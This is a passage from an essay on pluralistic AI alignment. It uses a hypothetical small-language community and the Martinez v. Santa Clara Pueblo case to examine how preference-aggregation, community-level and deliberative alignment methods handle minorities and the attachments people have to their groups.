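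*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, softens that last result. It shows that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the replies that people compared and the replies the original model tends to produce. Without that mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards does as well as any method, up to a constant factor. The paper concludes that RLHF does not usually break down merely because users disagree. Speakers of small languages may benefit less from this, because a developer with few natural conversations in their language will be tempted to collect comparisons on replies translated or written for the purpose.

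These guarantees all concern the average, and with the original numbers the merger has the highest possible average. A method with a perfect distortion of 1 would select it and leave the speakers with nothing. Nash learning would too, because it always selects an option that beats every other one head to head. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* points out that if 51% of people agreed about everything and mildly preferred that a powerful AI harm the other 49%, any rule that always picks the head-to-head winner would have the AI harm them.

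A developer who wants an egalitarian rule has to know whether a town is indifferent or evenly split, and can't tell from one comparison per person. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough, provided that utilities have a simple enough structure and the developer keeps each person's two answers together.

### Giving each group its own answer

An assistant that knows something about its users can give different users different replies. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, present an algorithm that takes a list of possibly overlapping groups and learns what to show people in each combination of groups. The algorithm gives every group the same guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population, measured against the best fixed mix of replies for that group. In a test on people's ratings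 of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite reply, the group's distortion approaches 1.

The amount of data required grows slowly with the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If 5,000 of an assistant's 500 million users speak Maite's language, a random sample of 100,000 users will contain one speaker on average. A developer could recruit speakers deliberately, but would first have to think of including them.

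The guarantee also assumes that a reply matters only to the person who receives it, which is true for coffee. But the school is either open or closed for everyone, so separate replies can't give the speakers M and the outsiders N. The hundred households show a worse problem. Each household's favourite reply to the question about itself is the advice to switch. An assistant that gave them all that reply would have a distortion close to 1 on those answers, but would leave every household 7 points worse off. Personalisation can protect a minority from a majority's tastes, but it encourages the separate decisions that can destroy something the minority's members share.

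### Protecting the worst-off group

When one decision applies to everyone, a developer can give priority to whichever group does worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate reward model for each group, then repeatedly adjusts the language model to raise whichever group's score is currently lowest. The developer chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm finds them from people's answers. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts her choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats these steps until the assignments settle.

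To show what happens without this protection, they first had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different preferences and trained one reward model on everybody's choices. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the first group's choices with 70.4% accuracy and the second group's with 66.8%. When the second group was ten times as large, accuracy fell to 42% for the first group, worse than guessing, and rose to 71.6% for the second. In evaluations by GPT-4, the max-min model's replies beat those of the untuned model 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. For a model trained on the ten-to-one data, the corresponding figures were 55.1% and 45.1%.

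In that experiment the minority gained and the majority lost nothing, so it hardly tests cases where protecting one group makes another worse off. The groups were also simulated, and differed only in which replies GPT-4 was instructed to prefer. A cluster of people with similar answers might be a community or just people who like short paragraphs. The children who no longer cared about the language would join the majority's cluster, and the minority would disappear from the calculation without anyone deciding that it should.

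In the town example, much depends on how the residents are grouped. Suppose that five of the ten speakers are dissenters who want the merger, and get 0 from M and 0.8 from N. The residents' preferences are now fixed, and only the grouping varies.

| Groups | Lowest group average under M | Lowest group average under N | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 residents together | 0.59 | 0.76 | N |
| 10 speakers; 90 outsiders | 0.50 | 0.40 | M |
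| 5 loyal speakers; 95 others | 0.57 | 0 | M |
| 5 loyal speakers; 5 dissenters; 90 outsiders | 0 | 0 | Tie |

Clustering by answers would probably produce the third grouping, because the dissenters choose as the outsiders do. A census of languages would produce the second. If the dissenters count as a group of their own, each option leaves some group with nothing. A common way to break such ties is to compare the next-worst-off groups, which favours the merger by 0.8 to 0.6. So with the same hundred sets of preferences, whoever draws the groups can determine whether the school closes. Maximising the minimum over individuals would avoid the need to draw groups, but it also ends in a tie at 0, and in a large population someone will nearly always get nothing.

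A less drastic approach is to maximise the sum while guaranteeing every group some minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues develop a family of such methods, which limit the harm to individuals or groups, and show that max-min is a special case. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the decision. A trained model's effects then reduce to one number per feature, and a planner can optimise over these numbers directly.

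Suppose the ten speakers are united again, the town faces many decisions with the same pay-offs as the school, and the speakers must average at least 0.3. The best plan chooses M in 30% of the decisions. Speakers then average 0.3 and outsiders 0.74, for a total of 69.6, slightly below the maximum of 72. This works well for decisions about street signs and library books. But it depends on benefits simply adding up across decisions, and a school open for three years in every ten will not teach many children to speak a language.

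### Discounting agreement within a group

Max-min methods give a distinct group more influence than its numbers would. Another family of rules gives it less. It grew out of quadratic funding, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *Liberal Radicalism*, proposed for dividing a charitable fund among projects:

funding for a project = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Each c is one person's contribution. A project gets 10 if one person gives 10, but 100 if ten people give 1 each, with the fund paying the other 90. This favours projects with many supporters, but it also rewards ten friends who agree to back one another's projects. *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) proposes using people's social connections to give less weight to agreement among people who already belong together than to agreement among people who don't. *Fair Decisions through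 Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) traces the original formula's problems to its treatment of individuals as isolated and selfish. According to *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design*, the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin has used a connection-oriented version since 2023 to direct $2.9 million.

A rule that doesn't treat people as isolated individuals wouldn't necessarily help the speakers, though communitarians might welcome it. In a simplified version for voting, n people from one group who vote alike count as √n votes. If all ten speakers vote to keep the school, their votes count as 3.2. If the ninety outsiders count as strangers to one another, they keep all 90 votes, and the speakers' share falls from 10% to about 3%. If the outsiders count as one group because they too share a language, they have 9.5 votes, and the speakers' share rises to 25%. A majority seldom thinks of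 itself as a group, so a designer who relies on the groups that people name may well choose the version that hurts the minority.

The rule also gives dissenters extra weight when they vote with the other side. If the outsiders form one group, five speakers who vote for the merger add √5, or 2.2 votes, to its total, while five extra outsiders would add less than 0.3. The designers want this effect because they assume that support from more than one group is better evidence that a proposal benefits everyone. That assumption is sensible when members of a group share the same information or have agreed to vote together. The ten speakers, however, agree because each of them stands to lose something, and the rule counts their ten losses as about three because they share a language.

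*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for social networks that gives communities a larger role. Labels would show for which communities a post bridges a divide or balances a debate. Communities could pay to give the content they value more weight in the feed, and those that the market serves badly would receive subsidies. Speakers of Maite's language might gain a good deal from such a subsidy. But before labeling a post as one that their community values, the platform would have to decide whether the five who dislike it are part of the community's view or an exception to it.

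## What methods that learn from whole communities capture

The rules for combining answers all start from separate individuals, even when they later sort them into groups. Community-level alignment instead fits a model to the preferences or norms of a forum, an ethnic group or a nation as a whole. In principle this could capture what Maite shares with the other speakers of her language better than a collection of separate answers. But researchers use the word "community" for very different things. To judge what a method could learn about her attachment, we need to know what kind of group it describes, whether people chose to belong to it, and whether they answer as members or only happen to be members.

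### What a forum votes for

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tests whether language models can work out what a particular community would prefer. Its communities are 6,919 subreddits, which are discussion forums on Reddit, and its 12,149 test items come from conversations between December 2020 and September 2025.

The models first need a description of each community, so Lin and Wei had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise a subreddit's fifty most upvoted posts as statements about the group's values and outlook. It also summarised the style, interactions and range of opinion in a thread's top twenty comments. The two summaries follow a distinction in social psychology between common-identity groups, whose members are attached to the group itself, and common-bond groups, whose members are attached to one another. Maite has both kinds of tie, but a summary of how strangers argue in a thread doesn't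 describe a bond between particular people, such as hers with her mother.

Each model then attempts four tasks. It picks the reply that the community liked best, usually from about four options. It predicts how the community's approval was spread over the replies. It writes a reply in the community's style. Finally, it uses a post, some replies and the spread of approval to work out which of several communities they came from.

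DeepSeek-V3, the best of the 17 models, picked the preferred reply 40% of the time, and the worst model did so 30% of the time. Guessing among the four replies would be right 25% of the time. The models had more trouble predicting how preferences were spread across the replies. Their highest score was 0.17, on a measure where 1 means the correct order of replies and 0 means no relation to it. Yet GPT-4o identified the community 84% of the time.

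A further test by Lin and Wei probably explains how a model can recognise a community so well yet know so little about what it likes. When they hid the votes, GPT-4o still identified about 78% of the communities, keeping 92% of its accuracy, so it must have relied mostly on the topics and wording. A reader can recognise a beekeepers' forum from mentions of hives without knowing what beekeepers disagree about. The 84% is therefore mainly evidence that models know what communities talk about.

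Writing in a community's style is a separate skill from identifying the community or predicting which reply it prefers. Three language models, including GPT-4o, were instructed to judge the written replies only on tone and style. They rated DeepSeek-R1 far above the rest, although it was the worst of the 17 models at identifying communities and among the worst at picking the preferred reply. An assistant that had picked up the idioms of Maite's village might therefore sound as if it understood the village when it didn't.

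Accuracy also fell in subreddits with few subscribers. Models did better when they saw raw conversations instead of a summary, so more text may be part of the remedy, but small communities have less of it. The newest model tested dates from mid-2025. Current models may well score higher in large and small communities alike, but that alone wouldn't close the gap between them.

The votes may explain some of the missing accuracy. Reddit publishes only a comment's net score, so a score of 5 could mean 10 votes for and 5 against, or 100 for and 95 against. Lin and Wei estimate the missing counts using the share of upvotes on the whole post, then treat each reply's share of the estimated upvotes as the community's preference for it. But early comments usually collect more votes than equally good later ones, and visitors can vote in most subreddits without joining. Voters also weren't asked what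 the community thinks, and an upvote can mean that a reply was funny.

The main limitation is that people choose their subreddits. A chosen tie can matter enormously, as the Libyan battalions showed, but a subreddit is easy to leave, and people who disagree with its outlook tend to go elsewhere. The members who remain will then agree with each other more than villagers do. Maite's village includes people who would have left if they could afford to, and others who stay for their parents' sake. A method that works on subreddits has not been tried on the harder case of a community where the dissenters remain.

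### A person as an intersection of communities

Lin and Wei also propose modeling an individual as an intersection of the communities she belongs to. To test this, they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on their Reddit data and had it predict individuals' answers to sociological surveys. It did better than a model that was only prompted with the person's demographic traits.

This is some evidence that knowing about communities helps predict individuals. It would be stronger if Lin and Wei had also trained a model on the same posts with the community labels shuffled, since practice at imitating opinionated people might improve predictions regardless of their community.

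They then gave the model one trait at a time. Religion was especially useful for questions about citizenship, and social status for questions about the role of government. A profile that combined all the traits did better than any single trait, and the answers from a single trait matched those from the combined profile less than half the time. Lin and Wei conclude that an individual "negotiates a unique stance" among her groups. This fits the idea that Maite may answer differently as a mother, a Catholic or a speaker of her language. However, both sets of answers came from the model, so the comparison shows how the model combines traits, and people may combine them differently.

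An intersection of communities also contains fewer people than one might expect. Suppose the language has 5,000 speakers, and 40% of them are practising Catholics. If 10% of those Catholics belong to a trade union, and 5% of those members have a son about to start school, only ten people are left. They have a good deal in common with Maite, but they may still disagree about the school, because one puts her union first and another her parish.

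### Members in a room together

Other researchers have gathered members of a group and listened to them. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) ran eight online focus groups for Google DeepMind between December 2022 and March 2023. The 44 participants were Americans from four historically marginalised groups: 12 women, 9 Latino participants, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians.

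Experts on abuse directed at each group listed its typical themes. The researchers used these themes to have a language model write conversations in which a chatbot gave questionable but not obviously hateful replies. Participants rated how appropriate the replies were, discussed them for 90 minutes with others from the same group, and rated them again. Two researchers turned the comments into rules. For instance, when someone said a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote a rule against being rude or judgemental towards users. They merged similar rules, leaving 38, and outside experts compared these with what participants had said.

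The new rules differed from those developers were using at the time. About 21% of the topics in the new rules concerned impartiality, compared with 4% in the rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, and none in those for Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama 2. Rules against causing harm made up 11%, compared with between 31% and 73% in the developers' sets. The examples may explain some of the difference, since people who had just read slanted remarks about their own group would naturally ask for fairness.

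The discussions also produced reasons that a rating would have missed. In one example, a chatbot said that African Americans are underrepresented in technology because they have less access to computers. A participant called this partly correct, but added that state governments don't provide the same services to Black schools. In another example, a chatbot with very little information told a student from rural Southeast Asia that she was no longer eligible for a scholarship. A participant worried that this could discourage someone from pursuing higher education.

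These groups are closer to Maite's case than subreddits are, because most people do not choose their ethnicity. The participants also had reason to answer as members, because the conversations were about their group and everyone in the session belonged to it. But they were strangers who identified themselves by two letters. Bergman and colleagues define a community by links that give its members a strong sense of collective identity, and recognise that their four groups are large and varied. Two women from different ends of the United States may both have experienced being talked over, but share no institution that would close if one of them left.

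Bergman and colleagues also did not ask participants to reach agreement, and they acknowledge that participants did not write the rules. A single person's remark could lead to a rule, so the list records what members raised, not necessarily what the group would endorse. Three groups objected to chatbots that make assumptions about users, and the researchers merged their separate versions into one rule about everybody. They kept the original comments, but a developer who trained a system on the merged rule would not learn from it why Latino participants had objected.

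What people discuss also depends on what they are shown. If a developer brought Maite and her neighbours together to talk about insults to their people, they would produce good rules about insults but might never mention the school. The researchers partly guarded against this by asking the first focus group in each pair what was missing from the examples, then including its suggestions in the examples shown to the second group.

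### Statements and votes

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to involve a large public in setting a model's principles. It builds on Constitutional AI, which trains a model to choose replies that fit a written list of principles. The researchers invited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, to propose principles and vote on them, instead of writing the list themselves.

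They used Polis, an online tool in which people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and then contribute their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. Polis then sorted them into two clusters by how they had voted, and the researchers ranked the statements by a measure called group-aware consensus:

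consensus on a statement = share of cluster A that agrees × share of cluster B that agrees

They adopted statements that scored above about 0.72, a cut-off they chose so that the new list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's existing one. Suppose cluster A is twice as large as cluster B. A statement with 95% support in A and 60% in B has 83% support overall, but it scores only 0.57 (0.95 × 0.60) and fails. A statement with 87% support in both clusters scores 0.76 and passes.

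*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 study of how alignment resembles legal interpretation, observes that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. This is true for groups that Polis does not detect. If 1,000 voters form clusters of 700 and 300, the smaller cluster might include ten speakers of a small language who all reject a statement that everyone else accepts. Multiplying the share of each cluster that accepts the statement gives a score of 1 × 290/300, or about 0.97, so it goes straight into the constitution. If the ten had counted as a separate cluster, the score would have been 0. As with max-min methods, the outcome depends on how someone draws the groups, but multiplying the shares makes the difference more extreme, because any group can veto a statement that all its members reject.

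The experiment clustered people by how they voted on statements. The clusters were not communities in any ordinary sense, because people didn't join them, inherit them or know which one they were in. Speakers of the same language would form a cluster only if they also voted alike on many statements unrelated to language, such as whether a chatbot should be friendly.

Still, the experiment made one important improvement on ordinary preference data by asking people what rules an AI system should follow with everyone. In the example of the hundred households, asking that question kept the language alive, while asking each household about itself led to advice to switch languages.

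Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one drawn from the public and the other from Anthropic. About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias than the other in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and scored about the same on language and mathematics.

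However, they had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that nobody had investigated how far such a model follows any specific principle. So even if Maite's neighbours had got a principle about small languages adopted, they could not have learned from the experiment what difference it made.

### Interviews about what matters

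Agreement on a statement can hide disagreement about what it means. On Polis, people supported statements that an AI should be fun and that it should always do the right thing. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that two people who vote for such a statement may not share a value. Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, is the working example behind the thick models of value described earlier. It interviews people instead of asking them to vote on slogans.

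The interview relies on an idea from Charles Taylor, and Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. If you are picking a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, you need one that is open, but you may also want one quiet enough for a serious talk. Only the second criterion reflects something you care about for its own sake. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks what a person pays attention to in such choices. If she answers with a slogan, it asks about a time when she acted on it or about somebody she admires. It then writes a "values card" listing what she pays attention to.

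Maite's card might include chances for her son to hear his grandmother's stories as she tells them, and moments when a neighbour is relying on Maite. Klingefjord and colleagues would call these criteria "constitutive", meaning that paying attention to them is part of living well. This claim is weaker than saying that an attachment is part of who Maite is, and a convinced liberal could accept it.

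To connect the cards, GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants judge whether the person in the story became wiser. If most say yes, the researchers link the two values for that kind of situation. They then rank the values with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. When participants judge one value wiser than another, it gains more if the other value is itself highly ranked.

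In the trial, 500 Americans each considered one of three questions: a Christian girl's request for advice about abortion, a parent's question about a boy who won't do his homework, and a question about the weapons rioters carried at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Half finished within 15 minutes. The trial produced a graph of 85 values and 100 links. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked highest.

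A card about informed autonomy, which came from a woman who had considered an abortion herself, rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This would interest a small community because, although one card proves little, it suggests how the method could help people with unusual experience. Other parents might recognise the wisdom in what Maite's grandmother's generation learned about losing a language, even though they would never have thought of it themselves.

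The unit here is a value in a particular situation, regardless of who holds it or which groups they belong to, and nobody answers on behalf of a group. One advantage is that no one has to classify Maite before listening to her. But the interview may change what she says. Klingefjord and colleagues contrast the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" with one participant's criterion, which is about helping a person find someone with more wisdom and life experience. The criterion is easier for outsiders to sympathise with, but a believer who thinks she owes obedience to her bishop would not regard a wise aunt as a substitute. If an interview always moves from rules to the purposes they serve, it will tend to lose the obligations that communitarians care about most.

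Some evidence counts against this worry. People whose opening answers sounded the most ideological felt as well represented by their cards as everyone else did. But they were judging a card that a persuasive chatbot had helped them write a few minutes earlier. The stories raise a similar doubt, since GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result. If GPT-4 writes better stories about people who outgrow their village than about people who come back to it, the graph may be biased towards leaving.

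### Drafting a common position

The Habermas Machine, which DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, comes closest to having people say what "we" think. The paper *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* explains how it works. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts possible group statements, for instance 32 of them. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the winning statement. Members then criticise it, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

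Suppose ten neighbours rank three statements. Four put a statement in favour of the small school first, three put one for the large school first, and three put a compromise first, the large school with Saturday classes in the language. The other seven all rank the compromise second. The compromise beats the small school by 6 to 4 and the large school by 7 to 3. The system's voting rule always selects an option that wins every head-to-head contest, so it would choose the compromise even though only three people ranked it first.

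Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided after the discussion than before. According to the paper, minority opinions influenced the first statements roughly in proportion to the minority's size, and influenced the revised statements more strongly than that. An online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public produced similar results.

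This is encouraging for minorities within a group, but the groups existed only for the experiment. The researchers assigned membership, so participants had neither inherited nor chosen it, and each question took about 15 minutes. Participants could agree on a statement without having to live together under it. Maite's neighbours could use the same system to produce a statement from an actual community, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it would work as well among people with old quarrels and shared property.

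The predicted rankings could also disadvantage them because, as the later paper points out, language models may be less accurate for people who write in another language or in non-standard English. If a neighbour writes two awkward sentences about the small school, the system could in effect cast her vote for the wrong statement. The round of criticism gives her a chance to object, but she has to do that in writing too.

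### Wider consultation since 2025

Later projects have been larger and more international, but the best known have mostly gone back to asking individuals. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* produced nearly 200,000 comparisons for its Community Alignment dataset. Despite the dataset's name, annotators gave only their personal opinions, so the data includes communities only as traits that several annotators share, such as nationality.

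The researchers' more useful finding for communities is that people's preferences varied much more than language models' replies did. They surveyed about 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the replies of 21 models. If both replies Maite sees recommend the large school for its exam results, a system can't learn from her choice what she thinks about the language, however many such comparisons she makes. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write replies that expressed deliberately different values. They don't recommend that AI systems adopt every preference this uncovers, and describe the ability to represent diverse preferences as "an important intermediate step".

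OpenAI tried something similar with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In August 2025 it reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge replies to contested questions, compared their judgments with the document, and changed some passages where the two differed. In Coyne's terms, these people supplied evidence but had no authority over the result, since OpenAI decided which changes to make. They also did not take part as delegates of any community.

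A more ambitious idea is to let communities adapt AI systems for themselves. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes combining community customisation with "polycentric" governance, in which many legitimate bodies share oversight. It argues that AI should actively help people flourish, but warns that AI could become paternalistic if a company decides what flourishing means. Under this proposal, speakers of Maite's language could decide for themselves how AI should advise them about schools. However, these are design principles that have not yet been trialled.

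### What a label predicts

Research on how people rate text gives little support for assuming that a user has the attachments typical of her ethnic, religious or language group, as a developer who can't consult the community might do. Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier reported in 2024 that traits such as age, sex, race and education explained less than 10% of the variation in ratings in existing datasets of subjective judgments, such as whether a comment is offensive.

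Training a model specifically to use such traits doesn't seem to help much. When Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues tried this on five rating tasks in 2025, their models' predictions improved, but mostly because the models had learned the habits of individual annotators. If only one annotator in the dataset is a 61-year-old widow with a doctorate, a model can use those traits to tell her apart from the others.

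In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values that might lie behind them. Another model used only this description, called a value profile, to predict how the same person would rate other texts. Value profiles predicted these ratings better than demographic traits did, though the original ratings predicted best. Grouping people with similar profiles also explained more of the differences in their ratings than the most informative demographic grouping did.

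Another advantage of a value profile is that Maite could read and correct it. Unlike a demographic label, it could include the sentence "thinks that speakers of her language owe it to one another to use it". But the model can only write that sentence if her ratings hinted at it, and it has to guess her reasons. It would probably have written the same profile for Maite and Ane from the ratings they gave before anyone offered tutoring.

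Labels cause another problem when a model uses them to imitate people. In a study published in 2025, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four language models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. When they told a model to answer as a member of a group, its answers were often closer to what outsiders imagined members would say than to what members said. The answers also varied less than those of real members, which the researchers call flattening.

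They trace both faults to training. Text on the internet often doesn't show who wrote it, and much of the writing about a group is by outsiders. Standard training also rewards a model for the most likely answer, so less common ones tend to disappear. For a small language, the training data may include more text by visiting journalists and linguists than by speakers. The model might then portray Maite as the devoted guardian of a dying language, and leave out the neighbour who speaks it daily but finds the campaign to save it tiresome. *CommunityBench* reduces the first problem by using posts from the forums themselves. But its models predicted the spread of opinion poorly, which suggests that flattening is hard to avoid even with such data.

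### Why a weak predictor can conceal a strong attachment

These studies don't show that group membership matters little to people, partly because most of the texts have nothing to do with any particular group. Suppose 200 people, half of them speakers of Maite's language, rate 100 texts for offensiveness. On 98 of the texts, the two halves give the same ratings on average. The other two texts mock the language, and the speakers rate them two points higher on average. Within each half, ratings of any text vary with a standard deviation of 1. Being a speaker then accounts for half of the variation in ratings of the two mocking texts, but only about 2% of the variation across the whole set. A researcher who reported only the 2% would be correct but would miss how much the mocking texts mattered to the hundred speakers.

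Members can also be equally attached to their group and disagree about what it needs. Some of Maite's neighbours want to save the small school no matter what. Others think the small school makes the language look backward, and would rather have the language taught well in the large one. A developer who tried to predict their choice of school from their language might do no better than chance, though they are all trying to keep the language alive. Such disagreement may even be a sign of attachment, since people seldom argue for years about something they don't care about.

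A label may also cover people with very different attachments. If 40 of 100 speakers feel deeply bound to the language and the other 60 don't, the average difference between speakers and everyone else will be modest, and it will poorly describe both the 40 and the 60.

This last example also shows why the evidence still counts against inferring attachments from labels. If an assistant assumed that all 100 speakers were attached, it would be wrong about 60 of them, and if it assumed that none were, it would be wrong about 40. More precise labels would help only if attachment correlated with another trait that the developer could observe.

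A label can suggest a question. If Maite writes to an assistant in her own language to ask about schools, the assistant has a good reason to ask whether she wants her son to be taught in that language, but not to assume her answer.

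## Who speaks when a member and the group disagree

Instead of guessing Maite's attachments, an assistant can ask her and the other speakers, but their answers may differ from hers. The hardest disagreements are about who belongs to the group, since a member may object to its membership rule precisely because she feels part of it. One such dispute, in a Native American community in New Mexico, reached the United States Supreme Court in 1978, and political philosophers still argue about it.

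### The Martinez case

Julia Martinez belonged to Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe with about 1,200 members living on its land. In 1941 she married Myles Martinez, a Navajo. Two years earlier, the pueblo's council had passed an ordinance that granted membership to the children of men who married outside the tribe but not to the children of women who did.

The trial opinion, *Martinez v. Santa Clara Pueblo* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, 1975), describes how this affected her daughter Audrey. Audrey grew up in the pueblo, spoke its traditional language, Tewa, and joined in religious ceremonies as members did. But she could not vote, hold secular office or inherit the family's rights to use communal land, and she would have no right to stay after her mother's death. She would have been a member if her father, rather than her mother, had been Santa Claran, or if her mother had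 never married.

In 1946 Martinez first asked the pueblo to recognise Audrey, and from 1963 she pressed the matter constantly. When her representative on the council refused to raise it, she got the governor's permission to address the council herself. She and other women in her position formed a committee and got the whole pueblo called to a special meeting. The rule did not change, so she and Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbids tribal governments from denying anyone the equal protection of their laws.

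The trial judge sided with the pueblo. He thought a court that overrode such a decision would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". An appeals court reversed him, and the U.S. Supreme Court then ruled for the pueblo by seven votes to one without deciding whether the ordinance was fair. It held that the Act let people go to federal court to challenge their detention by a tribe, but not to sue a tribe or its governor over anything else. Justice Byron White objected that this left the protection of Martinez's rights to the authorities she accused of violating them, since the council made the pueblo's laws and judged disputes about them.

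### What a system would have learned

Martinez thought the membership rule was damaging the pueblo culture it was supposed to protect. She pointed out that a parent's sex has little to do with whether a child grows up in the culture. Some children of male members had grown up far away, knew no Tewa and had never taken part in pueblo life, yet they counted as members. If a developer had built an assistant for the pueblo in 1970, a high score for the reply "enrol Audrey" would have contained none of this reasoning. Her preferences alone would have shown him that she badly wanted her children to be members, but he might have put this down to a family's interest in land.

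An assistant also could not have satisfied Martinez by agreeing with her that her daughter was a Santa Claran. She wanted the other members to recognise her daughter as one, and no system could do that for them.

A developer who started from the pueblo's norms would have found the ordinance, which was clear. But before 1939 mixed marriages had been rare, and the council had considered each case separately. Even after 1939, people prayed with Audrey as one of their own. A system trained on written law would have classed her as an outsider, while one that learned from everyday behaviour might have classed her as a Santa Claran. The pueblo's lawyers argued that the ordinance only wrote down ancient custom. The judge thought that having any fixed rule broke with tradition, but that this one drew on older expectations that name, kinship and home would follow the father.

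The judge also noted that 89 of the 148 members living elsewhere in 1971 were women, and took this as a sign that the old expectations hadn't disappeared. Another possible explanation is that the rule drove away some of the women who had married outsiders. If so, a developer who learned the pueblo's norms from its residents would have underrepresented the people the rule hurt most.

Deliberation might have done better, because it could have uncovered the reasons for the rule. The council had adopted it after a sudden rise in mixed marriages strained the pueblo's resources. If members had discussed that openly, they might have considered giving the children a vote but no land. But Audrey's membership is the point in dispute, so either inviting her to a meeting of members as an equal or leaving her out assumes an answer. A developer can't avoid this choice by using a better voting rule or a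 more skilful mediator.

The pueblo itself eventually changed the rule. According to *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012), a short news report, members voted overwhelmingly to change it. Santa Clara Pueblo's *Tribal Membership; Regulation of Non-Members* (2025) records that the 1939 rules ended in December 2014. Under Santa Clara Pueblo's *Tribal Enrollment Code* (2026), a child with one member parent, mother or father, can now become a member if a majority of the council agrees.

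People who favour leaving such matters to the group can point out that the pueblo's own members chose the reform, and critics can answer that it took 75 years. Either way, an assistant that had learned the pueblo's official norms in 2011 would have presented the rule as settled, a year before the voters rejected it.

### Protecting a group and restricting its members

Philosophers call people like Martinez internal minorities, meaning members in a weak position within a group that is itself weak in the wider society. Okin's *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* describes a tension between the feminist aim of making women equal and the multiculturalist aim of preserving endangered cultures. In the original 1997 essay, she argued that group rights tend to strengthen the men who speak for the group. She wanted women, especially young women, to take part in any negotiation over such rights. She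 also suggested that women in a strongly patriarchal minority might be better off if their culture died out or, preferably, reformed itself.

Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, objected that Okin portrayed minority cultures as monolithic. The Martinez case partly supports both positions. The ordinance did to women roughly what Okin feared. But the woman who fought it was defending Santa Clara culture as she understood it, and she would have lost more from that culture's extinction than she did from the ordinance.

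Will Kymlicka tried to reconcile the two aims in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He distinguished external protections, which shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, from internal restrictions, which limit what the group's own members may do. He argued that liberals should support many external protections but oppose internal restrictions. He defended minority cultures for the choices they give people, so a group that denies its members choice undermines the case for protecting it, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

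The distinction is useful for assistants. If speakers of Maite's language ask an AI company to mention the risk of closure whenever a parent asks about the small school, they are seeking protection from a market in which their interests don't count. If they ask it not to tell parents how to transfer a child to the large school, they are restricting one another. Some rules do both, as the 1939 ordinance did when it protected scarce land from newcomers by disadvantaging women who married outside the group.

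Kymlicka also thought that outsiders don't always have the right to force a change to an unjust rule, and he was reluctant to let federal courts overrule self-governing tribes. The pueblo's history strengthens his case. The trial judge described the pueblo as a people living under conquest since 1680, so another order from the conquerors' courts would have been an injury even if it was fair. An AI company based in the same majority society has no better claim to rewrite the pueblo's rules. But the company can decline to overrule the council without arguing the council's case to Martinez.

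Kymlicka judges whether a group is liberal partly by whether it defines membership by integration into the culture rather than by descent. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, considers this test more problematic in practice than Kymlicka acknowledges, and cites the Martinez case. Audrey would easily have passed a test of integration. The pueblo now applies a similar test to people born before the 2014 reform who have only one member parent. They must state how well they speak Tewa, how far they have joined in community life, and whether they have ever disobeyed a council directive. A test of integration can therefore come to measure obedience, which would count against those who had objected most.

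### The right to leave

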